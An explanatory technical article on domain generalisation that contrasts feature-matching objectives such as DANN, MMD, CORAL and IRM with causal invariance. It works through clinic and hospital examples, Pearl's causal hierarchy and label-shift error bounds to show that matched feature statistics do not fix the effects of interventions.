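# Matched Feature Distributions and the Effects of Interventions Across Domains

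## What are matched features, and what is an intervention on one?

Domain generalisation means training a machine-learning model on labelled data from several settings, called domains, so that it predicts well in a new domain from which no data are available. A domain may be a hospital, a camera or a country, and is formally a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Many methods use feature matching, which trains a neural network until its internal features have the same distribution in every training domain. Whether changing those features has the same effects in every domain is a separate, causal question.

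Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can end in blindness, is one example. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used a deep-learning system to find the disease in photographs of the eye. Room lighting varied, some cameras had degraded, and staff used dilating eye drops inconsistently, all of which affects the photograph but not the patient's disease. Wang and Veitch (2022) use this deployment as their model of a shift between domains in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*.

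Wang and Veitch add in a footnote that the clinics differed particularly in the cases the system rejected as too uncertain. The MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system, which was over 90% accurate in the laboratory, rejected more than a fifth of all images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a prospective Thai study in which the system matched retina specialists but rejected 8% to 39% of images. The Thai results are therefore good evidence that clinic conditions change the images, but much weaker evidence that they lead to wrong diagnoses.

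In the idealised version, a team has photographs and diagnoses from eleven clinics and wants a network that works in a twelfth. X is the photograph, Y is the diagnosis, D is the clinic, and N is the nuisance factor (lighting, camera wear, eye drops). If the team could also collect undiagnosed photographs from the twelfth clinic before training, it would face an easier problem, called unsupervised domain adaptation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the same distinction. They note that without data from the new domain, a method has to assume that some statistical regularity holds in both the training and test domains, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume.

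Several of the best-known matching objectives began in domain adaptation, where they align a labelled source domain with an unlabelled target. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) describes how researchers now use the same objectives to align source domains with one another, expecting features common to all of them to work in a new domain too.

### How training matches features

The network has an encoder h, which turns the photograph X into a vector of numbers Z = h(X), called the representation, and a head g, which turns that vector into a prediction Ŷ = g(Z). Ordinary training adjusts both parts to lower the average error on the pooled data. Suppose, as Wang and Veitch do, that staff more often leave the room light on for patients who see badly. Brightness then helps predict the diagnosis, so the network will learn to use it under ordinary training, even though staff at the next clinic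 may have other habits.

Feature matching adds a penalty to the training objective:

minimise over h and g:  Σ_d R_d(g ∘ h) + λ · Δ(h)

Here R_d is the average prediction loss in domain d, Δ(h) measures how much the distribution of Z differs across domains, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in their choice of Δ.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (DANN), measure the distance with a second classifier, the domain classifier, which estimates from Z which domain an example came from. Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower its error, and adjusts the encoder to raise that error while keeping the label predictions accurate. A "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the domain classifier allows both adjustments in a single pass by passing Z forward unchanged and multiplying the gradient by −1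 on the way back. If the best domain classifier has error rate ε, the distance between two domains is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), which is 2 when the domains are perfectly separable and 0 when the classifier does no better than chance.

A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues motivates the method. It bounds the error in the target domain by the sum of the source error, the distance between the domains, a remainder that is small only if some single classifier does well in both domains, and terms that shrink as the sample size grows. Ganin and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem, with two interlocking crescents as the source and a copy rotated by 35° as the target. The adversarially trained network classified every point in both domains correctly, while a plain network fitted the source but misclassified part of the target.

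Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no second classifier. It starts from a kernel k(z, z′), a function that scores the similarity of two feature vectors, commonly exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²). The average of k(Z, ·) over a domain is the domain's mean embedding μ, and the penalty is the squared distance between two embeddings:

MMD² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² = E k(Z₁, Z₁′) + E k(Z₂, Z₂′) − 2 E k(Z₁, Z₂)

where Z₁ and Z₁′ are independent draws from domain 1, and Z₂ and Z₂′ from domain 2. The penalty is thus large when features resemble others from their own domain more than they resemble features from the other domain. For the class of kernels called characteristic, as Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, explain, the embedding preserves all the information in the distribution, so an MMD of zero means identical distributions. The method is in current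 use: *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) adds an MMD term to an adversarial one, to catch finer differences that adversarial training may miss.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares only covariance matrices. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, use the penalty

Δ = ‖C₁ − C₂‖²_F / 4q²

where C₁ and C₂ are the feature covariances in the two domains, q is the number of features, and the subscript F marks a sum of squared entries. This asks for less than MMD does, since two distributions can share a covariance matrix and still differ in mean or shape. (The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested matches means as well.) Sun and Saenko also point out a degenerate solution: an encoder that maps every image to one point has a penalty of zero, and no head can classify anything from its output. They therefore train the penalty and the classification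 loss together. Over six transfers between three collections of office images, average accuracy rose from 70.1% without adaptation to 72.1%. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies the same penalty to radiation spectra.

All three penalties have class-conditional versions, which compare diseased eyes with diseased eyes and healthy eyes with healthy eyes. This is straightforward in domain generalisation, because every training domain has labels. Li and colleagues compute a mean embedding for each class in each domain, then penalise the spread of those embeddings around the class average, summed over classes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include an adversarial version, C-DANN, in their comparison.

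### Three equalities between domains

Behind these objectives stand different ideas of what should stay the same. For every pair of domains d and d′:

- marginal invariance: P(Z | D = d) = P(Z | D = d′)
- class-conditional invariance: P(Z | Y, D = d) = P(Z | Y, D = d′)
- sufficiency invariance: P(Y | Z, D = d) = P(Y | Z, D = d′)

DANN and MMD are designed to produce marginal invariance, and CORAL a partial form of it. Wang and Veitch note that notions of invariance often contradict one another, and a small calculation supports this. It uses a single feature Z that equals 1 when the network detects a lesion. Z is equally reliable in two clinics, but one clinic has three times as much disease as the other.

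| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 1), share of patients with retinopathy | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| P(Z = 1 \| Y = 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(Z = 1 \| Y = 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(Z = 1) | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| P(Y = 1 \| Z = 1) | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Class-conditional invariance holds, but the other two equalities fail because of label shift, a difference between domains in how common each label is. If P(Y) and P(Z | Y) are both the same across domains, then so is the joint distribution P(Z, Y), and all three equalities hold.

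Sufficiency invariance has a training objective of its own. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), look for an encoder on top of which one head is optimal in every training domain:

minimise over h and g:  Σ_d R_d(g ∘ h),  subject to g minimising R_d(· ∘ h) for every d

With squared error or cross-entropy loss, the constraint holds exactly when E[Y | Z = z] is the same across domains at every z they share. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a short proof. For a binary label, this condition is sufficiency invariance restricted to the shared values of z.

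### Observing a value and setting it

Every quantity so far is one that an observer could estimate by recording what happens in the clinics and touching nothing. Describing what happens when somebody does touch something takes a structural causal model: a set of equations, one for each variable, that says how each variable arises from its direct causes and random noise. Cut down to two variables, an example from Arjovsky and colleagues reads:

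Y ← Gaussian(0, 2σ²)
W ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The second number in each bracket is the variance. The arrows run one way because Y comes first and W is generated from it. Given W = w, the expected value of Y is about 2σ²/(2σ² + 1) times w, which is 0.95w in a domain with σ² = 10 and 0.98w in one with σ² = 20.

An intervention, written do(W = w), replaces the equation for W with W = w and leaves the other equation unchanged. Y still has mean zero, whatever w is. With σ² = 10, the expected value of Y is about 9.5 if we observe W = 10, but 0 if we set W to 10.

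Observation and intervention can also give different probabilities when neither variable affects the other but both share a common cause, called a confounder. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are elderly, that 30% of the elderly and 10% of the rest have retinopathy, and that nurses leave the light on for 80% of the elderly and 20% of the rest. Among photographs taken with the light on, 26% show a diseased eye; with the light off, 14% do. If the clinic ordered the light on for everybody, or off for everybody, the figure would be 20%. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | N = on) = 0.26, while P(Y = 1 | do(N = on)) = 0.20. Wang and Veitch base their account of domain shift on a hidden common cause of this kind. Its distribution varies from clinic to clinic, which changes the association between nuisance factor and disease, while the causal mechanisms stay fixed.

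### Three ways to intervene on a feature

W and the room light are quantities in the world, whereas a learned feature is a number that a network computes from a photograph. "Intervening" on a learned feature can mean several things, which researchers do not always distinguish.

One intervention is to change the nuisance factor behind the input and see whether the feature changes. A nurse photographs the same eye with the light on and with it off, and the team compares the two feature vectors. Wang and Veitch write X(n) for the photograph that would have resulted if the nuisance factor had been n. They call a feature counterfactually invariant if it takes the same value on X(n) and X(n′) for every n and n′. This condition applies to each photograph, whereas a matching penalty compares collections of photographs. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang,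 Li and colleagues, 2023) places a similar condition on the prediction Ŷ, which should be the same for any two images that share the core factors behind the label, however much they differ in background or style.

Another intervention is to change, in the world, whatever the feature stands for, and watch Y. This assumes that the feature stands for something definite, such as the extent of leaking vessels. The result also depends on the direction of causation. Wang and Veitch treat retinopathy as a cause of the image, so editing the signs of disease out of a photograph would not cure the patient. Cheng and Li (2026) explicitly connect interventions with matching in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*. They note that class-conditional invariance describes observed distributions and does not constrain P(Y | do(Z_k = z), D), where Z_k is one coordinate of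 the representation.

The third is a feature edit, which happens entirely inside the trained network. The experimenter overwrites part of Z, runs the head on the result and records the change in Ŷ. Cheng and Li replace one segment of the representation with a value drawn from the pooled training domains, keep the rest, and count how often a correct prediction stays correct. This experiment is easy to run and needs no patient, but it tests only the network. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the core factors produce the label Y, while the image produces the prediction Ŷ. Overwriting all of Z with z gives the prediction g(z) in every clinic, because all clinics share one head. The effect of an edit can differ between clinics only through the part of Z that the experimenter leaves in place, or through its relation to Y.

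Suppose, then, that training has succeeded, and that one of the three observational equalities holds exactly in all the training domains. What remains open depends on the kind of intervention:

- For a change in the nuisance factor: does h(X(n)) = h(X(n′)) hold for individual inputs, for all n and n′?
- For a change to the feature in the world: is P(Y | do(Z = z), D = d) the same for every d? This is interventional invariance, and selection diagrams, causal graphs that mark the mechanisms in which domains may differ, help to settle when it holds.
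- For a feature edit: when Z_k takes the new value z and the other coordinates keep theirs, does the distribution of Ŷ, or the rate at which Ŷ equals Y, change by the same amount in every d?

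## Can domains agree on every feature statistic and still respond differently to an intervention?

Yes, two domains can have the same joint distribution of feature and label and still differ in what happens to the label when someone sets the feature from outside. A feature can also have the same effect in both domains while its observed relation to the label differs. Two examples with binary variables show both cases.

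Both examples concern changes made in the world, not edits inside a network. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (Kivva, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) borrows a case from earlier work in which several hospitals hold electronic health records and researchers want to know whether sleeping pills affect lung disease. In the examples here, each domain is a hospital and X is a patient's record. Z is 1 if the patient takes sleeping pills, Y is 1 if the patient has lung disease, and the encoder reads Z from the record without error. The numbers below are invented.

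### Example A: identical data, different effects

In domain 1, the pills are harmful. Half the patients take them, effectively at random, and Y equals Z with probability 0.8.

In domain 2 the pills do nothing. Half the patients have a hidden condition U, say a breathing problem that keeps them awake. Everyone with the condition takes pills and nobody else does, so Z = U. The condition also leads to lung disease, and Y equals U with probability 0.8.

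The share of patients who take pills and have the disease is the same in both:

domain 1: P(Z = 1) · P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
domain 2: P(U = 1) · P(Y = 1 | U = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The other three combinations also match, at 0.1 for pills without disease, 0.1 for disease without pills, and 0.4 for neither. Marginal, class-conditional and sufficiency invariance therefore all hold exactly. Every matching penalty is zero, and a single head is optimal in both domains, as IRM requires.

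Now suppose that both hospitals give the pills to everybody. In domain 1 the disease follows the pills, so P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) = 0.8. In domain 2 the intervention removes the equation Z = U, but Y still depends on U, which remains a fair coin:

P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

If both hospitals withdraw the pills instead, the figures are 0.2 and 0.5. The pills raise the risk by 60 percentage points in one domain and not at all in the other. The example supports Cheng and Li's warning about class-conditional invariance and shows that it also applies to the other two equalities. A feature edit would not reveal this difference, because both domains use the same head.

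### Example B: the same effect, different data

This time the pills and the hidden condition both raise the risk, by the same amounts in both domains:

P(Y = 1 | z, u) = 0.2 + 0.4z + 0.3u

U is again a fair coin. The domains differ only in who takes the pills. In domain 1, Z equals U with probability 0.9, because doctors prescribe mainly to patients with the condition. In domain 2, the probability is 0.1, because doctors mostly avoid prescribing to them. Half of all patients take the pills in both domains, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

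Giving pills to everybody leaves U a fair coin, so in both domains

P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75

Observing that a patient takes pills, by contrast, is evidence about U. By Bayes' rule, P(U = 1 | Z = 1) is 0.9 in domain 1 and 0.1 in domain 2. Hence

domain 1: P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87
domain 2: P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63

| | A, domain 1 | A, domain 2 | B, domain 1 | B, domain 2 |
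|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Z = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(Y = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| P(Z = 1 \| Y = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| P(Z = 1 \| Y = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| P(Y = 1 \| Z = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| P(Y = 1 \| Z = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(Z = 1)) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(Y = 1 \| do(Z = 0)) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

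So neither kind of invariance implies the other. Example B has no label shift, yet class-conditional and sufficiency invariance both fail, and a training objective that enforces either one would penalize a feature whose effect is the same in every domain. That penalty is justified for predicting disease from records, because a head fitted in domain 1 would give pill-takers in domain 2 a risk of 0.87 when their actual rate is 0.63. It is a mistake for deciding whether to prescribe the pills, because a doctor needs the effect of Z to be stable across domains, and it is.

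*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) gives a realistic counterpart to Example B, a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays and features of their style, such as text and colouring. Style preferences vary between hospital departments, and nobody records the department. In the paper's causal graph, conditioning on the image or its style introduces the unstable association, so the only stable observational distribution is the overall rate of pneumonia. The distribution of pneumonia given the image, with the style set by intervention, is stable and still informative.

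Schur, Kühne and colleagues (2026), in *Outstrumental Variable Regression*, use the disagreement between domains to estimate the effect. They assume that the effect is linear and the same everywhere, and subtract one domain's regression of Y on the feature from another's. The shared effect cancels, leaving a difference that carries information about the confounding, and they adjust for it. In Example B, this difference is −0.24 at Z = 1 and +0.24 at Z = 0. Because it completely determines Z, adjusting for it leaves no variation in Z from which to estimate an effect, so the method cannot work with this binary feature. Where the method can work, it also requires that the differences between domains determine the confounding bias, an assumption that observational data alone cannot verify.

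### Why observations leave the effect open

In both examples U is the only possible common cause of Z and Y, and two formulas cover all four domains:

P(Y = 1 | Z = z) = Σ_u P(Y = 1 | z, u) · P(u | z)
P(Y = 1 | do(Z = z)) = Σ_u P(Y = 1 | z, u) · P(u)

Observing Z changes the weights on U; setting Z does not. Example B alters only P(u | z), which appears in the first formula and not in the second. Example A alters both P(Y = 1 | z, u) and P(u | z), in such a way that the first sum stays the same. (Selection diagrams turn this comparison into a graphical test.)

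*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) gives three conditions that together ensure the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every domain: the function that produces Y is the same, its noise has the same distribution, and the noise is independent of those causes. If U is counted as part of the noise, Example B violates only the third condition, while Example A violates the first and third. In Example A, Y depends on Z in only one of the two domains, but the effects of the two violations cancel and the conditional distribution stays the same. The three conditions are therefore not necessary for this distribution to be stable.

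The general result behind these examples concerns Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines its three layers. Layer 1 contains statements about observed probabilities, such as P(Y | Z). Layer 2 adds interventions, such as P(Y | do(Z)). Layer 3 adds counterfactuals, such as the probability that a patient who took the pills and fell ill would have stayed well without them. For a given structural causal model, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on all lower-layer statements also agrees with it on all higher-layer statements.

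Their causal hierarchy theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal cycles. Models that agree on all layer-3 statements count as one, and each resulting class is represented by a point in a space. The set of models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure (ordinary volume) zero in that space, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of having layers that collapse.

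For layers 1 and 2, the proof shows the stronger result that collapse never happens. Every model has an alternative with the same observational distribution but different interventional distributions. If any of the variables depend on one another, the alternative has a single hidden variable that causes all the observed ones, as in domain 2 of Example A.

If the variables are independent, the rival model instead contains a real effect that the data do not show. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery are uncorrelated and half the patients recover. The treatment does nothing in one model, but in the other, treating everybody raises recovery from 1/2 to 3/4, because the quarter of patients it would help all go untreated. The models can also differ in the direction of causation. Suppose that lung disease causes sleeplessness, so that Y is a fair coin and Z equals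 Y with probability 0.8. The joint distribution is the same as in Example A, and giving everybody pills would leave the disease rate at 0.5.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. Researchers often infer effects from observations, but they need assumptions about the causal structure to do so.

More data of the same kind do not help, because an intervention can produce cases that never occur otherwise. In domain 2 of Example A, nobody takes pills without having the hidden condition, but do(Z = 1) creates such patients. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in trained networks. The experiment used images of three handwritten digits in which the ink's hue tracked the digit's size. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples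 made no errors on held-out images. When the experimenters edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with the shape-based ones.

### How far apart the effects can be

Observations do set some limits. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the bounds

P(Z = 1, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) ≤ 1 − P(Z = 1, Y = 0)

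An order to take the pills doesn't affect patients who already take them, so those among them with the disease, 0.4 of all patients in Example A, would still have it under the order. The data don't show how the order would affect the half who do not take pills. All of them might have the disease, or none, so the effect lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. Two domains with Example A's data could therefore differ by as much as 0.5, compared with the gap of 0.3 between the two domains in the example.

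The interval has width 1 − P(Z = z), as *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) restates, so the bounds are weaker for rarer values. In that paper's example with four treatment levels, the interval for one level runs from 0.023 to 0.882. A learned feature usually varies continuously. Any exact value then has probability zero, so the interval has width 1 and the bounds exclude nothing.

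The same arithmetic shows that matched domains add little information about the effect. In Example B, the bounds are 0.435 to 0.935 in domain 1 and 0.315 to 0.815 in domain 2. A researcher who assumes that the effect is the same in both domains can take the overlap, 0.435 to 0.815, which is narrower than either interval. In Example A, the two intervals are identical, so adding the second domain doesn't narrow the bounds.

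### What kind of coincidence Example A requires

Example A needs two differences between the domains to cancel exactly. Domain 2 lacks the effect of Z on Y, and it has just enough confounding to replace the missing association. To see how exact this must be, let Z equal U with probability r in domain 2, and let Y equal U with probability q. Then

P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

and the data match those of domain 1 only if this equals 0.8. With r = 1, q must be 0.8; with r = 0.9, q must be 0.875. The solutions form a curve in the square of possible values, and a curve has no area. If r and q came from any smooth distribution, an exact match would have probability zero.

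This violates faithfulness, the assumption that equalities in the data come from the causal structure and not from coincidence. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite the general result that, for a fixed causal graph, such violations have measure zero under any smooth measure on the parameters. This is a serious argument for trusting an exact match, but it has limits.

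Real data can never show that two domains match exactly. With r = 1 and q = 0.79, the two domains differ by 0.01 in P(Y = 1 | Z = 1), while the interventional probabilities remain 0.8 and 0.5. Each domain needs about 13,000 patients who take the pills for a gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

Cancellation does not always require fine tuning. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) studies when stability across a finite set of domains singles out the direct causes of Y. The theorem needs an explicit condition that shifts do not cancel, and Patel notes that this condition can fail in ordinary models. For example, if the response of Y saturates, a shift in one cause can push Y into a range where shifts in the other causes no longer affect it. Patel also assumes that no domain changes the mechanism that produces Y, and that the noise terms are independent of one another.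 These assumptions exclude Example A regardless of the data.

Observing the same distribution in more domains does not show that they share a mechanism. Suppose twenty hospitals all show the joint distribution of Example A. Each could have the mechanism of domain 1 or domain 2, so about a million assignments of mechanisms fit the same data. Twenty accidental matches are hard to believe if the hospitals' mechanisms vary independently, but independence is itself an assumption about how domains arise. Even if all twenty share one mechanism, the twenty-first may have the other. Ibeling and Icard conclude that assumptions strong enough to justify causal inferences cannot be verified statistically, even in principle.

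Even if the effect is assumed to be the same in both domains, its size can't always be recovered. For linear models with a hidden common cause, Kivva and colleagues prove that the effect can be identified from two domains if a single known part of the mechanism changes between them, such as the strength of the confounder's influence on Y. The effect can't be identified if the noise in both the treatment and the confounder changes.

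Finally, the measure-zero argument assumes that Z is given and that its statistics match by chance, which would be very unlikely. A learned feature is different, because training penalizes mismatched statistics and so searches many possible encoders for one whose output matches.

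## How does training for matched features create the gap?

A matching penalty compares distributions of feature values, but it doesn't constrain which inputs the encoder maps to the same value. Training can therefore bring the penalty to zero by mapping inputs from different domains to the same value even when their labels differ. The encoder then creates the gap, even if the inputs have the same effect in every domain.

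### Folding two domains together

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) studies unsupervised domain adaptation, where the target has no labels. It gives an example in which the input is a single number x.

- Source: x is uniform on (−1, 0), and the label is 1 if x > −1/2, otherwise 0.
- Target: x is uniform on (1, 2), and the label is 1 if x < 3/2, otherwise 0.

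One rule classifies both domains perfectly: predict 1 when x lies between −1/2 and 3/2. Now let the encoder add 1 to negative inputs and subtract 1 from positive ones. The feature z is then uniform on (0, 1) in both domains, so any measure of distance between the two distributions is zero. But the label is 1 where z > 1/2 in the source and where z < 1/2 in the target. Whatever a head predicts at a given z is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates satisfy

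ε_S + ε_T = 1

for every possible head. A head that makes no errors in the source is wrong about every target input.

In the same example, suppose x itself determines the label, and someone sets the feature to 0.75 by changing x within their own domain's range. In the source, they would set x to −0.25, which has label 1, and in the target, they would set x to 1.75, which has label 0. So P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0.75)) is 1 in the source and 0 in the target, although P(Z) is identical. Unlike in Example A, where the domains had different mechanisms, the same rule connects x to the label in both domains here, and the encoder creates the difference.

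Changing the encoder to map target inputs to 2 − x removes the problem. The features are still uniform on (0, 1), but now the label is 1 where z > 1/2 in both domains. Both encoders have a penalty of zero and allow a source error of zero, so without target labels the training objective doesn't favor the harmless one.

The example is consistent with the theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that motivates DANN. The remaining term in the theorem's bound is the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve on the two domains. Zhao and colleagues point out that this term is 0 for the raw inputs and 1 after the fold. Training lowers the source error and the distance between domains, both of which it can estimate, but it does not detect the increase in the remaining term.

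In domain generalisation every training domain has labels, so the prediction loss would rule out this particular fold between two training domains. It does not rule out such a fold for the unseen domain, so an encoder that maps inputs from (−1, 0) correctly may still send inputs from (1, 2) to the wrong half of the feature space.

### When labels are more common in one domain

The fold is avoidable, but some error is unavoidable when marginal matching meets label shift. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total error using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

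D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2

where KL(P ‖ M) is the average, under P, of the logarithm of P/M. With base-2 logarithms, D_JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Its square root, d_JS, is a proper distance, so going through intermediate points never shortens the route. The proof goes from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions, and finally to the target labels:

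d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d_JS(Ŷ_T, Y_T)

The middle term is at most d_JS(Z_S, Z_T), because both domains use the same head, and applying one function to two distributions cannot move them further apart. Each outer term is at most the square root of the error rate in its domain. Hence

d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) ≤ √ε_S + √ε_T ≤ √(2(ε_S + ε_T))

and, provided the left side is not negative, squaring gives

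ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

Suppose that half the source examples and 90% of the target examples have label 1, and that the features match perfectly. Then D_JS between the source and target label distributions is about 0.147, and the source and target error rates must sum to at least 0.073.

This bound is loose. With matched features, the head predicts 1 for the same share p of examples in both domains. The error rate in each domain is at least the difference between p and the true share of 1s. Since the true shares are 0.5 and 0.9, the two error rates add up to at least |p − 0.5| + |p − 0.9|, which is never below 0.4. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) applies a general bound of this linear kind to pairs of training domains. In that bound, the distance between label distributions is at most the distance between feature distributions plus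 the losses in the two domains. When label shares differ, strong alignment therefore raises the training loss, which conflicts with the basic requirement that the predictor be optimal in every training domain.

In the first section's example, 10% of patients in Clinic A and 30% in Clinic B are diseased. An encoder that makes no mistakes in Clinic A assigns Z = 1 to 10% of the photographs there. If the distribution of Z is the same in both clinics, 10% of Clinic B's patients also have Z = 1, so at least 20% of its patients are diseased but have Z = 0. Every patient with Z = 0 in Clinic A is healthy, but at least 22% of those with Z = 0 in Clinic B are diseased. Setting Z to 0 would therefore correspond to a different change in each clinic.

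Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, three collections of digit images with different label shares. In four transfers between them, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. These 2019 runs used small networks with two convolutional layers and are now mainly of historical interest. They also do not isolate the cause of the decline, because folding can produce the same pattern without any label shift.

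### What later work on label shift changed

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the lower bound to any number of classes and proposes aiming for a different condition, generalised label shift, in which P(Z | Y) is the same in source and target but P(Y) may differ. This condition is the same as class-conditional invariance. A feature that always equals the label satisfies it, but violates marginal invariance whenever label proportions differ between source and target.

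Without target labels, nobody can compare the classes directly. The method instead gives each source example with label y the weight w_y = P_T(Y = y) / P_S(Y = y), and matches the target features to the weighted source features. The weights come from the equation

C w = μ

where C holds the share of source examples with each combination of predicted and true label, and μ holds the share of each prediction in the target. In the clinic example, the feature detects 90% of diseased eyes and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. With Clinic A as the source and Z as the prediction, the equations are

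0.09 w₁ + 0.09 w₀ = 0.34
0.01 w₁ + 0.81 w₀ = 0.66

with the solution w₁ = 3 and w₀ ≈ 0.78. The calculation correctly finds that disease is three times as common in Clinic B, using no diagnoses from there.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues created a strong label shift in the MNIST and USPS digits by keeping only 30% of the source images from half of the classes. DANN reached 83.2% accuracy on the target. Weighting its adversarial loss by the true label ratios raised this to 94.4%, whereas weighting only the classification loss gave 84.5%. Because only the weights changed, these results are much better evidence that differing label shares cause the damage than the 2019 curves are. They also found that unweighted matching merged digits over-represented in the target with under-represented ones, as in the clinic example.

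Weighting does not fix the problem in the fold example. Both labels are equally common in each domain, so a perfect source classifier yields weights of 1. The weighted penalty is zero, but the target error is still 100%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted matching guarantees class-conditional invariance if the same division of the feature space separates the classes in both domains. The fold violates this condition, and checking it requires target labels.

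In domain generalisation, training can compare the classes directly, but it then has to give up marginal invariance, as Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove for class distributions that are linearly independent. For a binary label the argument takes one line. If P(Z | Y) is the same in both domains, then

P_S(Z) − P_T(Z) = (P_S(Y = 1) − P_T(Y = 1)) · (P(Z | Y = 1) − P(Z | Y = 0))

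Under label shift the first factor is not zero, so the marginals match only if the second factor is zero, meaning Z carries no information about the label. This conflict is common in practice. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) cites benchmarks, including medical imaging and wildlife monitoring, in which label shift often accompanies a change in the inputs. Which invariance to give up depends on the causal structure.

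### Artefacts that all training domains share

Class-conditional matching prevents the fold between labelled domains, but it keeps any artefact that has the same relation to the label in all of them. Suppose nurses in all eleven clinics retake a photograph with a brighter flash when they suspect disease. The flash leaves a reflection that predicts the diagnosis equally well everywhere. If disease is also equally common everywhere, a feature that detects the reflection satisfies all three observational equalities exactly. Switching off the brighter flash would change the feature without changing the patients' eyes, and the feature would be useless in a twelfth clinic without this habit. Adding more clinics that share the habit would not help.

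Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, call such features pseudo-invariant. They give the example of pictures of bears whose fur colour is a stable clue in the training domains but not in the test domain. They also show that an encoder can construct such a feature from nuisance factors that vary between domains.

Take two nuisance factors, brightness and blur, and code the diagnosis as Y = 1 or −1, each equally common. In each clinic, the two factors are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of Y times the following values:

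| | Brightness | Blur | 0.4 × brightness + 0.2 × blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training clinic 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Training clinic 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| New clinic | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The combination in the last column has the same distribution given Y in both training clinics, although neither brightness nor blur does on its own. The label shares are also equal, so every matching penalty is zero and the same head is optimal in both clinics. The sign of the combination gives the correct diagnosis for 98.7% of training patients but only 1.3% of patients in the new clinic. If a nurse brightens a photograph by one unit, the combination rises by 0.4, so it is not counterfactually invariant.

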